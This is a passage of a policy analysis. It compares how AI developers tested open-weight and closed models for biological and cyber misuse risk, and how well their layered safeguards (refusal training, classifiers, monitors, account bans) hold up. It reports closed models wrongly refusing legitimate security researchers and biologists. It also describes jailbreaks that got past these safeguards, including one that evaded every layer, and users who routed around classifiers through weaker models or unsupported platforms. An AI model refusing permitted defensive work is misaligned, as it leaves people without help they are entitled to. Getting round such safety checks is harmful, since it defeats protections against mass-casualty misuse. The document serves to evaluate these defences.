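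Preregistration is useful because it stops a company from changing its criteria after seeing the scores. Outsiders can be sure of this only if they can see the criteria or if someone independent holds a dated copy. The model card gives part of the criteria: OpenAI used the score of an 80th-percentile expert as an "indicative threshold" on TroubleshootingBench. But OpenAI has not published which expert baselines a model would have to beat to count as High, or whether failing one test can outweigh passing several others.

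OpenAI's two answers to METR are compatible, since a company can set thresholds in advance and still treat them as only one consideration. But the more freely its leaders can depart from them, the less the preregistration is worth.

METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. It acknowledges this is difficult when a developer introduces a new test, as OpenAI did here. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly and show each update to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. This would have been worth doing for gpt-oss, because the fine-tuned model scored close to o3 on several tests and o3 was itself close to the threshold.

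### The comparison OpenAI declined to run

OpenAI also turned down an urgent recommendation that bears directly on the value of safeguards. A reviewer proposed scoring closed models as users encounter them, with every refusal counted as zero, and then calculating a combined score in which another model answers the questions the closed model refused. This would show how far an open model can make up for a closed model's refusals.

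Suppose a closed model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly if it never refused. It refuses 40, including 24 that it would have answered correctly, so its users get 36 correct answers. Then someone releases an open model that answers half of the 100 questions correctly, including half of the 40 that the closed model refuses. A person who uses the open model for those 40 questions and the closed model for the rest gets 36 plus 20, or 56, correct answers.

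**Correct answers still withheld = correct answers lost to refusals − correct answers the open model supplies in their place**

After the release, refusals withhold 4 correct answers, down from 24. But comparing capability alone makes the release seem to add nothing, because the open model scores 50 and the closed model scores 60.

The earlier formula for the value of safeguards assumes that a misuser uses either the guarded closed model (R, here 36) or the best open one (O, here 50), not both. In this example, a misuser who combines them reaches 56, so an open model can reduce the value of safeguards by more than the formula would give from its score alone.

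OpenAI declined because closed models had not refused the benign proxy tasks in its past testing. These tasks are harmless stand-ins for malicious ones, and they make up most of its biology tests. Counting refusals as zero doesn't change the score of a model that refuses nothing, and the exercise doesn't show how an open model would help with truly malicious tasks. OpenAI is right about this, since the reviewer's method would have produced almost the same numbers on most of the tests.

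But the objection does not apply to Gryphon Free Response, which asks openly about biological threats and is the only test in the set where refusals made a difference. OpenAI itself names it as the exception. When models other than gpt-oss refused its questions, Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated sampling to get answers. Although one test would not have settled the matter, they could have reported what o3 scored on Gryphon with its refusals intact, how much of the gap the fine-tuned gpt-oss filled, and how much effort it took to get past the refusals.

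A test that substitutes benign questions for harmful ones can measure a model's knowledge but not what its safeguards prevent, because safeguards are designed to let benign questions through. A guarded model's high score on such a test therefore shows little about how it would respond to harmful questions.

### What the o3 comparison assumes

OpenAI did compare gpt-oss with a closed model in biology, but it used the helpful-only o3, which Wallace and colleagues treat as an upper bound on what misusers could get from the public version. A high estimate for o3 is cautious when assessing how dangerous o3 could be, but less cautious when assessing how much gpt-oss adds, because it makes the addition look smaller.

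The comparison sets R in the formula equal to C, the closed model's full capability, which amounts to assuming that o3's safeguards stop almost nothing. On that assumption, a fine-tuned gpt-oss that is no better than o3 gives misusers nothing new. If the safeguards do stop a good deal, R is lower, and gpt-oss may give misusers more help than they could get before. Releasing it then adds more risk than the comparison suggests, unless another open model already offers the same help.

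OpenAI's argument that gpt-oss is harmless because it is no better than helpful-only o3 works only if misusers can already get about as much help as o3 gives without safeguards. If they can, the safeguards on the public o3 prevent very little harm.

OpenAI has two good replies. First, it needed the helpful-only o3 for a different purpose, to judge whether gpt-oss had reached High. That is a question about capability, and refusals would have obscured the answer. Second, if harm rises slowly below High, the value of o3's safeguards against severe harm and the harm added by gpt-oss could both be small.

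The other reply is that OpenAI's case on marginal risk relied mainly on comparisons with rival open models, so the assumption about o3 matters only where gpt-oss outperforms them. On OpenAI's evidence, that is mainly in troubleshooting. Even there, o3 scored higher than gpt-oss, and the public o3 would probably have answered the test questions because they were fairly innocuous.

How o3 would respond to someone troubleshooting an obviously dangerous procedure remains uncertain. It might refuse, or OpenAI might notice the conversation and ban the user. Neither could happen with a downloaded copy of gpt-oss after someone had removed its refusals. One would expect safeguards to be most valuable in such cases, but OpenAI's comparison cannot measure their value there.

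The reviewer's proposal would not have measured it fully either. Counting refusals as zero assumes that no one gets past them, while using the helpful-only model assumes that everyone does. The truth is somewhere in between. To find it, OpenAI could have given skilled testers a fixed amount of time to get openly harmful help from the public o3, with all its safeguards running, and then compared the results with those from the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This test would have needed hazardous questions and experts cleared to grade the answers, which is a lot to arrange in 14 business days. It would also have missed the deterrent effect of bans and reports to the authorities, but it would have produced an estimate of R, which the comparison lacks.

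### How other developers compare

Critics can fault OpenAI's study partly because OpenAI published so much of it, including the urgent advice it rejected and its reasons. Other developers have often published less for critics to examine. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of recent open-weight models had estimated potential harm from how often the released model refused unsafe prompts.

In May 2026, the American research organisation RAND published a wider survey, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. They argue that developers mostly use evaluation practices designed for closed models, which miss risks particular to open weights, and they propose four criteria. Of the 37 model families examined, one met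 all four and most met none.

The count alone does not establish that gpt-oss was the exception. A poor result also does not always mean that a developer was careless, because the methods are still immature. RAND co-author Stephen Casper also led a paper on the field's unsolved problems, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O’Brien and colleagues, 2026).

The value of safeguards is also harder to estimate when other developers have not tested their open models after hostile fine-tuning. The published scores for those models probably understate the capabilities misusers can already get from them, which makes the safeguards on closed models look more valuable than they are.

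## The safeguards OpenAI and Anthropic kept on closed models

On 17 July 2025, nineteen days before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a closed system that browses the web, runs code and carries out long tasks. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August, two days after gpt-oss. It treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before deployment.

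OpenAI concedes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It applied the High label as a precaution, because its previous models were already close to the threshold and it thought several small gains could add up to crossing it.

The agent was modestly more capable than o3, the model OpenAI compared gpt-oss with. SecureBio found that a helpful-only version of the agent performed at about o3's level, except on tasks that required gathering material from many sources. On ten very hard biology questions of that kind, the agent answered four correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts who spent a few hours with the agent thought it could greatly help graduate students with laboratory experience, but they also found that it gave wrong details that could set a semi-experienced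 user back by months. OpenAI therefore kept heavy safeguards on the agent and released the weights of gpt-oss, even though the two models scored fairly close to each other on most of its biology tests.

### From refusal to account ban

OpenAI designed its biological safeguards for a user who keeps asking. With outside experts, it mapped the steps by which someone might turn a known virus into a weapon, and concluded that they would need the model's help over weeks or months. That gives the company time to notice them. OpenAI describes four protections for ChatGPT agent:

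1. OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with a weapon and to give only general answers on dual-use topics, meaning research that could serve either medicine or an attack.
2. A fast classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, checks whether the conversation concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model works out what kind of biological risk the content poses and blocks dangerous answers. This monitoring covers all of the agent's traffic.
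3. Automated systems and human reviewers look for people who are trying to create a biological threat. OpenAI bans their accounts, tries to stop them from returning under new ones and may inform the police in extreme cases.
4. Vetted customers in fields such as biodefence can get a less restricted version, which answers dual-use questions in detail but still refuses to help with weapons. OpenAI was still building this programme when it launched the agent.

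OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes nearly the same protections for GPT-5's reasoning models, with additions for its programming interface. Businesses use that interface to build their own products, so OpenAI may not know whether a suspicious request comes from the business or from one of its customers. OpenAI therefore lets developers attach an identifier to each end user, so it can block one person without cutting off the whole product. It may also ask developers for identity or payment details.

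OpenAI applied the same monitoring to gpt-5-thinking-mini, the successor to o4-mini. But it released gpt-oss-120b, which comes close to o4-mini in general ability, with only refusal training and data filtering as safeguards.

### How well the layers work

| Layer | Test | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 (main reasoning model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Safe answers to hard prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates | 87.9% | 92.1% |
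| Refusal training | Safe answers to risky prompts resembling real traffic | 96.9% | 95.7% |
| Topic classifier | Biology content that it recognised | 96.0% | Same classifier |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous content that it caught in a set of difficult cases | 83.8% | Same monitor |

If the layers failed independently of one another, a reader could combine these results into a rough estimate:

**Share of attempts that get through = share of unsafe answers × (1 − share that the monitoring catches)**

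ChatGPT agent gave unsafe answers to 12.1 per cent of the testers' prompts. The two monitoring stages together would catch about 80 per cent of those answers (0.960 × 0.838), so about 2.4 per cent of attempts would succeed. Because the monitoring would catch about four unsafe answers for every one it missed, a persistent user would probably attract attention before collecting much.

The independence assumption is doubtful, though, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitor. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most questions in a field, would succeed far more often. But the monitor's test set included examples that had beaten an earlier version, so its score is lower than it would be on ordinary misuse. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an outside critique, calls the training and the monitor "moderately robust" and warns that sophisticated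 users may well do better than the test prompts did.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, attacked the whole system and found seven universal jailbreaks that worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched them all. The institute had inside information that an ordinary attacker would lack, including the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI also ran two days of its testers' traffic through its enforcement process, and reviewers banned every active tester.

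OpenAI hired 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack GPT-5's programming interface. In about 380 hours they reported 46 possible jailbreaks. Three produced specific information that OpenAI considered useful for making a weapon, and it found that its monitor would have blocked all three. But the UK institute found one jailbreak that evaded every layer of safeguards. OpenAI was patching it when it published the model's system card, and argued that anyone developing the same attack would have triggered many warnings and eventually a ban.

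These results suggest that the safeguards make misuse slower and riskier, but they don't show how much harm the safeguards prevent, because a tester who extracts a forbidden answer has not shown that the answer would help a real project.

### An experiment with novices

One of OpenAI's tests came closer to measuring the help a misuser gets from a guarded model, which is R in the formula for the value of safeguards. OpenAI recruited people without a background in biology, most of them contractors trained in other sciences or engineering, to take hour-long quizzes about producing two dangerous biological agents. On one quiz they could use search engines but no language model, and on the other they also had ChatGPT agent.

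For the first agent, the average score was 44.7 per cent without ChatGPT agent and 50.5 per cent with it. For the second, it was 37.8 per cent without it and 36.9 per cent with it. OpenAI concluded that the system had no large effect. The study could reliably detect only large effects of at least 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. An hour is also short compared with the weeks or months that OpenAI expects an attacker to need.

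The experiment had no group that used a helpful-only version. If such a group had also scored about 50 per cent, the safeguards would have made no difference in that hour, and the model itself would have been little use to novices. If it had scored 80 per cent, the safeguards would have withheld a great deal of help. OpenAI gave experts a helpful-only version but did not publish this comparison for novices.

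### What ASL-3 added at Anthropic

Anthropic keeps its main models closed, so users cannot avoid its safeguards by switching to an open-weight Anthropic model. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company assigns models to AI Safety Levels, each with its own protections. In May 2025 it launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under the third level, ASL-3.

The relevant threshold resembles OpenAI's High level. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic scientific education to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 was this capable. But Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests related to such weapons, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.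 Anthropic could no longer rule out this capability, so it activated the protections while it continued testing. It judged that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 had not come near the threshold.

The main protection is Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that defines prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses. It generates artificial examples of each kind and trains language models on them to recognise harmful exchanges. These classifiers monitor Opus 4's inputs and outputs and can stop an answer in real time. Slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards. Anthropic also pays researchers who report universal jailbreaks, watches public forums and black markets for others, and aims to strengthen its defences within days or weeks of finding one. Vetted organisations can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

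At launch, Anthropic's real-time classifiers covered only biological weapons. Its advisers thought the danger lay in long, repeated help with a difficult project, so Anthropic did not design the classifiers to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. In its announcement, Anthropic describes the target as help beyond what is possible without large language models. By that standard, an answer can be worth blocking even if an open-weight model would give it. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has the same effect.

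ASL-3 also covers theft of model weights, and Anthropic reports using more than 100 security controls to protect them. Some kinds of access require two people's approval, and Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that copying them at the limited speed gives staff time to notice. Anthropic pays for these controls to keep outsiders from getting its weights, while developers of open-weight models deliberately let anyone download theirs.

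### Computing costs and false refusals

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it described the extra computing that its classifiers need as "moderate" and gave no figure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that an earlier research version of the classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points.

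*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports that a successor system needed one-fortieth of the computing of its baseline, a classifier that reads each answer together with the question. The new system refused 0.05 per cent of ordinary traffic, or about 500 requests in a million, whereas the earlier version would add 3,800 refusals per million.

About 35 per cent of the difficult cases that OpenAI's reasoning monitor flagged as dangerous were harmless. OpenAI deliberately accepted more false alarms so that the system would miss fewer dangerous exchanges. The rate would be different in everyday use, where dangerous requests are rarer but harmless ones are easier to recognise.

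An average over all traffic includes many people, such as those asking for recipes, who will never trigger a biology classifier, so it understates the burden on those most affected, such as a virologist who may trigger one every day. The burden on biologists has probably grown, because Anthropic launched more recent models, most notably Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use research questions.

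### Defenders on the wrong side of the filter

The same difficulty is more acute in cybersecurity, because defenders often need to do what attackers do. CBS News reports that Claude Opus and Fable were among the closed models that blocked Hugging Face's work on the July 2026 break-in, and that the company had to turn to open-weight models to investigate. Its investigators had been trying to reverse-engineer the attack, working backwards from the evidence to see how it operated.

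Open models therefore reduce both the harm and the benefit of safeguards. If a closed model wrongly refuses a defender, the defender can download an open model instead, just as a misuser can. But if the best open model is weaker than the system an attacker is using, the defender works at a disadvantage during an emergency.

By then OpenAI had extended its layered safeguards to cover hacking. For GPT-5.5, it lists safety training, a conversation monitor, enforcement against individual users, and access based on trust, much like its biological safeguards. In August 2026 it expanded Daybreak, its programme for vetted cybersecurity professionals. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, many defenders had faced high refusal rates on leading models from several companies.

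Daybreak's lower tier offers GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, without its system-level cyber guardrails. The upper tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber, which, as Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* explains, OpenAI built on Sol and trained further for exploit development and advanced security research. OpenAI measured how often each version would handle advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system:

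| Version | Who can use it | Advanced cyber requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | Ordinary users | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without system-level cyber guardrails | Daybreak's lower tier | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak's upper tier | 95% |

Removing the outer guardrails barely changed the result, so almost all the refusals on this test came from the model's own training. If OpenAI had published Sol's weights, people would have removed that safeguard first. The figures suggest that a company with a closed model can give defenders much more help without giving it to everyone. They don't measure how often the ordinary version refuses legitimate work, because OpenAI chose the test requests for their difficulty and risk.

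Vetting also has a cost. An organisation under attack may not have joined the programme, and a small one may never qualify.

### What Anthropic found by watching

A refusal score does not measure what happens after a model blocks a request. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September report behind Anthropic's disclosure about Claude and biological weapons, gives a clearer picture of what can happen next. It describes five cases, all involving working scientists. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm, and it withholds their names, institutions and countries.

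The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the application, but Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from regions where the company does not offer its services. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and with governments.

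A refusal score would not reflect any of this. But the platform's operator was back within days, and also changed the service to send biology requests to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic does not specify whether those models had open weights. That makes little difference to the value of Claude's safeguards, because a weakly guarded closed model can supply the missing help just as an open one can. The O in the formula should stand for the best alternative of either kind.

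In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over weeks of planning work on bird flu viruses adapted to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, which are weaker and less guarded. Anthropic estimates that the models gave mainly clerical help, and much less help than a stronger model would have.

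That estimate is about as close as a developer has come to describing the value of a safeguard in a real case. But it compares a strong Claude with a weak one and leaves out the open-weight models the researcher could have used instead. The researcher apparently stayed with the weaker Claude models for a long time, perhaps because they were good enough for the task, or perhaps because people do not switch to the most capable alternative as readily as the formula assumes. If switching is slow, safeguards prevent more than a comparison of capabilities suggests.

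The other three cases show how much the classifiers let through. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted one user a complete grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The classifiers allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. They also blocked little of the work of two toxin researchers, because Anthropic had designed the classifiers to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were experts designing new molecules. Anthropic banned the two researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions. Anthropic concludes that a classifier cannot reliably judge an expert's intentions, and that the only safe way to offer advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users.

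It is hard to estimate from any of this how much harm was prevented. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives a total of 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, but that figure is even less informative because it covers every kind of violation.

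### How much the spending reveals

Both companies accepted slower or costlier services, annoyed some legitimate customers and paid for reviewers, testers and security staff. Even a small chance of preventing a catastrophe would justify this spending, so it doesn't show that they expect their safeguards to prevent a great deal of harm. Suppose a company spends 100 million dollars on safeguards against an attack that would do 200 billion dollars of damage. The spending is justified if it lowers the probability of the attack by 1 in 2,000. OpenAI and Anthropic both activated their protections because they could not exclude a danger, which fits this kind of reasoning.

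A company also has its own reasons to spend money on safeguards. It would bear only part of the damage from an attack, but it would suffer lawsuits, new regulation and a ruined reputation if people traced the attack to its model. It may also want to keep its public promises, and both companies had written policies that required safeguards at this level. These motives could lead it to spend more or less than the harm prevented would justify.

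The spending also doesn't show that the companies had compared their safeguards with what open models offer, since their thresholds measure danger against a world without today's language models. OpenAI's published tests show a modest difference in ability between gpt-oss and ChatGPT agent, but provide little evidence of how much more harm that difference would allow. The novice experiment could have provided better evidence if OpenAI had added one group using the helpful-only agent and another using the fine-tuned gpt-oss.

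## Google's Gemma 3 beside Gemini 2.5

Google, like OpenAI, develops both open-weight and closed models. Its Gemma models are open-weight and small enough to run on one machine, while its larger Gemini models are closed. On 12 March 2025 Google released Gemma 3 in four sizes, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, and published one paragraph on the models' knowledge of weapons. In August it published several pages on the same danger in a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and launched that model with extra safeguards.

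### A knowledge test for Gemma 3

Google expected people to modify Gemma 3. *Introducing Gemma 3*, by Farabet and Warkentin (2025) of Google DeepMind, reports more than 60,000 user-made variants of Gemma models in the first year and advertises recipes for fine-tuning the new one.

Gemma 3 was better at science than Gemma 2, so Google tested whether it knew things that would help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes the test as multiple-choice questions about facts, using Google's own set for biological, radiological and nuclear topics and a separate set for chemical hazards. Google concludes that the models' knowledge in these areas "is low", but gives no scores, expert baseline or threshold for concern. Farabet and Warkentin describe the result as a low level of risk, which is a stronger claim than a test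 of factual knowledge can support.

Google ran its safety tests on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3, which it had trained to follow requests and avoid harmful content. Neither the safety section of the technical report nor the launch post mentions giving the model a browser or testing a version fine-tuned to be dangerous, which was the central test in OpenAI's gpt-oss study. Google also offers Gemma in a pre-trained form without refusal training, so an attacker who starts from that form has no refusals to remove.

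A low score on a knowledge test is still some evidence that a model is less likely to be dangerous. Google DeepMind later explained that it uses such questions because they cover information an attacker needs, although having the information is not enough to carry out an attack. A high score therefore doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. But Gemma 3's result applies only to the model working from memory, and access to a browser can help considerably, as it did for gpt-oss.

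### Google's reasons for releasing the weights

Google acknowledges in the technical report that releasing weights is irreversible and calls for rigorous assessment. It had tested earlier Gemma models for capabilities relevant to extreme risks. For Gemma 3 it chose a "streamlined" set of tests, reasoning that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. It reserved in-depth testing for models that might pose a heightened risk. Google made an exception for the CBRN questions because Gemma 3 had improved in science.

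Google also made an argument about marginal risk. It expected the release of Gemma 3 to have a "negligible effect on the overall risk landscape" because larger and powerful open models were already available.

The leaderboard in the same report complicates that argument. It ranks models by which answers people prefer in blind comparisons, and DeepSeek R1 was the only open model above Gemma 3 27B. People's preferences are a poor guide to dangerous knowledge, and one stronger model may be enough to support the argument. But R1 has 671 billion parameters, while Google promoted Gemma 3 as able to run on a single chip, and the launch post shows rivals that needed up to 32. A person who can't run or retrain R1 may well be able to do both with Gemma 3, so the release could add some risk even though a stronger model was already public.

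Google adds that it had not yet received any report of malicious use of Gemma. This is weak evidence, because Google cannot monitor downloaded copies.

### What Google found in Gemini 2.5

Google assesses its strongest models under its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy similar in purpose to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The policy defines "critical capability levels", at which a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google also sets an alert threshold below each level, so it has some warning before a model reaches that level.

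In the CBRN domain, a model reaches the critical level if it can significantly assist a "low-resourced actor" and so substantially increase that actor's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with someone who uses no generative AI.

Google concluded in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that Gemini 2.5 Pro, its main closed model that year, had not reached this level, but found that the model's accurate and detailed answers could lower barriers at several stages of some attacks. This evidence was not public when the model was released. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had released 2.5 Pro without a model card, although a spokesperson said the company had tested the model beforehand.

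Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, did reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes the evidence:

- On multiple-choice tests of biology and chemistry, Deep Think beat every earlier Gemini model.
- Specialists read its answers to open-ended questions about steps in an attack. Some answers were more precise and usable than before, but the model did not consistently help with all the hardest steps.
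- Eight internal and seven external experts worked through particular attack scenarios. They estimated that the model gave substantial help with some parts, compared with searching the web.
- Outside testers found some improvement in planning, along with errors that only an expert would notice.

Google based its decision on the experts' scenarios and the model's general ability. It said it needed more study to determine whether Deep Think had reached the critical level itself, and added protections in the meantime.

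Those protections resemble the ones on ChatGPT agent: training and outside systems that block dangerous answers, monitoring with human review, and account bans. Google also limits how fast people can send requests. Google, like OpenAI, expects an attacker to need many exchanges, which makes detection more likely. Before launch, an internal council reviewed a safety case, a written argument that these measures dealt with the risks Google had identified.

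In cybersecurity, Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached the alert threshold for significantly helping human attackers, and Deep Think reached it too. Deep Think solved all 13 of Google's medium-difficulty hacking challenges but only 3 of 13 hard ones, and Google judged that it had not reached a critical level.

### Different yardsticks for the two tracks

The closed model was far more capable. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, Deep Think scored 87.6 per cent and Gemma 3 27B scored 29.1 per cent. Google published the Gemma score later, in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), and the two results may not cover exactly the same questions.

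| | Gemma 3 27B | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Anyone can download it | Only through Google |
| Size | 27 billion parameters | Undisclosed |
| Published CBRN tests | Multiple-choice questions | Multiple-choice and open-ended questions, expert scenarios, outside testing |
| CBRN result | Knowledge "low" | Alert threshold reached |
| Attacker considered | None specified | Someone with few resources |
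| Compared with | Other open models, in the argument for release | No use of generative AI |
| Protections against misuse | Filtered data and training against harmful answers | The same, plus blocking systems, monitoring and account bans |

Google can defend much of this difference, since it makes sense to spend more effort on a model that is more likely to be dangerous. Its use of different baselines for the two models is harder to defend. Google asked whether Deep Think would help an attacker who otherwise had no generative AI, but it defended the release of Gemma 3 partly by arguing that attackers already had other open models. If it had compared Deep Think with the open models of August 2025, it would presumably have found less uplift, and so less harm for its safeguards to prevent.

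Google would also need to assume a different attacker for an open model. For Deep Think it assumed a novice, but novices can download copies of an open model that experts have modified. Google would therefore have to consider that novice together with the expert OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

### When a capability gap is enough

Google's principle about testing the stronger model is sound under certain conditions. Suppose Google tests a closed model without its safeguards, brings out as much capability as it can, and finds a level S that is below the critical level T. An open model has capability G on release, and an attacker can add an amount Δ by fine-tuning it and giving it tools. The open model is also below the critical level if

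**G + Δ ≤ S < T**

A wide gap between G and S makes this more likely. If S is 70, a model that starts at 40 would have to gain more than 30 points to overtake the closed model, but one that starts at 65 would only have to gain more than 5.

Gemma 3 scored far below Gemini 2.0 Pro, a closed Google model of the same generation. On GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the graduate-level science test that OpenAI used for gpt-oss, Gemma 3's largest version scored 42.4 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 64.7 (guessing would score 25). On SimpleQA, which tests recall of facts through short questions, they scored 10.0 and 44.3. Google trained Gemma 3 by distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The small model usually remains weaker than the larger one.

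But nobody outside Google can tell how large Δ was. Extra training added little to gpt-oss, which was already a reasoning model. Gemma 3 had no reasoning mode, so an attacker may have had more to gain by training it further. The argument also depends on which stronger model Google had in mind, and the technical report does not name one where it states the principle.

Google judged Gemini 2.5 Pro to be below the critical level for CBRN, so its test results could have helped clear a weaker open model. Deep Think's results could not be used this way because Google did not know whether it was below that level. As Google's closed models approach the critical levels, testing them becomes less useful for clearing open models, and Google has to test the open models directly.

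### Gemma 4 and the shrinking record

Google released Gemma 4 in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page describes it as built from the research behind Gemini 3. Gemma 4 has a reasoning mode, and its largest version has 31 billion parameters. Over three generations, Google published fewer results on dangerous capabilities as the models improved.

| | Gemma 2 27B (2024) | Gemma 3 27B (2025) | Gemma 4 31B (2026) |
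|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 34.3% | 42.4% | 84.3% |
| Published CBRN result | Knowledge "low" | Knowledge "low" | None |
| Published hacking result | Much weaker than Gemini 1.5 Pro | None | None |

In *Gemma 2* (2024), Google reported that the model lagged well behind Gemini 1.5 Pro on capture-the-flag hacking challenges. A year later, Google described Gemma 3 27B as comparable to Gemini 1.5 Pro on general benchmarks, but the Gemma 3 technical report includes no hacking test that would show whether the gap in hacking had also closed.

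The safety results in Gemma 4's technical report and its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, concern content policies. Google tested how often the models produced material such as hate speech, sexual content or dangerous instructions, and found very few violations and a large improvement on Gemma 3. It turned off external safety filters for these tests but left the model's own training against harmful answers in place. Neither document reports a test of a maliciously fine-tuned version.

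Google says Gemma 4 undergoes "the same rigorous safety evaluations" as Gemini, but doesn't make clear whether these include the Frontier Safety Framework tests. If they do, Google has CBRN and hacking results for Gemma 4 that it chose not to publish. If they include only the content tests, Google may never have measured these capabilities. Google DeepMind published a separate report under the framework for the closed Gemini 3 Pro.

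This matters more for Gemma 4 because it has roughly caught up with the closed models of 2025 on some tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 19.5 per cent without tools, compared with 21.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 scored 80.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 74.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached Google's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Two general benchmarks cannot prove that Gemma 4 would reach it too, and a model of 31 billion parameters may lack much of the specialised knowledge that a larger one has. But the scores are a good reason to test whether it does, and Google's own rule calls for an in-depth assessment when risk may be heightened.

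Google could still argue that Gemma 4 adds little to what other open models offer, since at least seven of them ranked above it on the preference leaderboard in June 2026. But those models all had 744 billion parameters or more, while a compressed Gemma 4 31B takes about 19 gigabytes and runs on a consumer graphics card. In the safety section of the new technical report, Google doesn't repeat the claim of a negligible effect. It says only that it shares models when it is confident that the benefits significantly outweigh the foreseeable risks.

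Google also relaxed the legal terms. VentureBeat reports that earlier Gemma models had a custom licence that restricted harmful uses, while Gemma 4 has the standard Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restrictions. The change probably matters more to companies' lawyers than to people who want to misuse the models.

### Measurements that would settle the matter

The easiest step would be to publish Gemma's scores on the tests Google already runs on Gemini. Several of the biology and chemistry sets come from outside organisations, and Google ran each 100 times per Gemini model with the answers in different orders. Gemma's scores on those sets would give G and S on the same scale, in the domain that matters. To estimate Δ, Google would have to fine-tune Gemma as an attacker might, add a browser and test it again. It would also have to disclose roughly where its alert threshold lies, because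 readers cannot otherwise judge whether a gap is wide.

Even then, scores on questions would measure danger only indirectly. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct method, in which 46 technical and 32 operational experts rated attack plans, and each plan's four to six ratings were averaged. Google could use a similar method, under tight security, to compare plans by novices who had only web search, novices who also had a modified Gemma, and novices who had Gemini without its safeguards. If the Gemma group did no better than the web-search group and the Gemini group did much better, the capability gap would justify the lighter testing. If the Gemma group did about as well as the Gemini group, Gemini's safeguards would be blocking help that anyone could get by downloading Gemma from Google.

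## Meta's Llama 4 and xAI's Grok 2.5

Two months before it released Llama 4, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework, a policy for deciding which models it could release (Meta, 2025). The framework is built around six catastrophic outcomes, three involving cyberattacks or fraud and three involving chemical or biological weapons. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the weights of Grok 2.5 in August 2025 on the simpler basis that the model was a year old.

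### What "uniquely enable" means

For each outcome, Meta describes threat scenarios, which are essential parts of the path to the catastrophe. In one, a small group with little or moderate skill learns to carry out complex laboratory work. Meta then places the model at one of three levels.

| Level | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Stop development |
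| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | No release unless mitigations bring the risk down to Moderate |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release |

A model "uniquely enables" a scenario if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Meta uses this test to decide whether to stop developing a model, and a lower threshold, significant uplift, to decide whether to release it.

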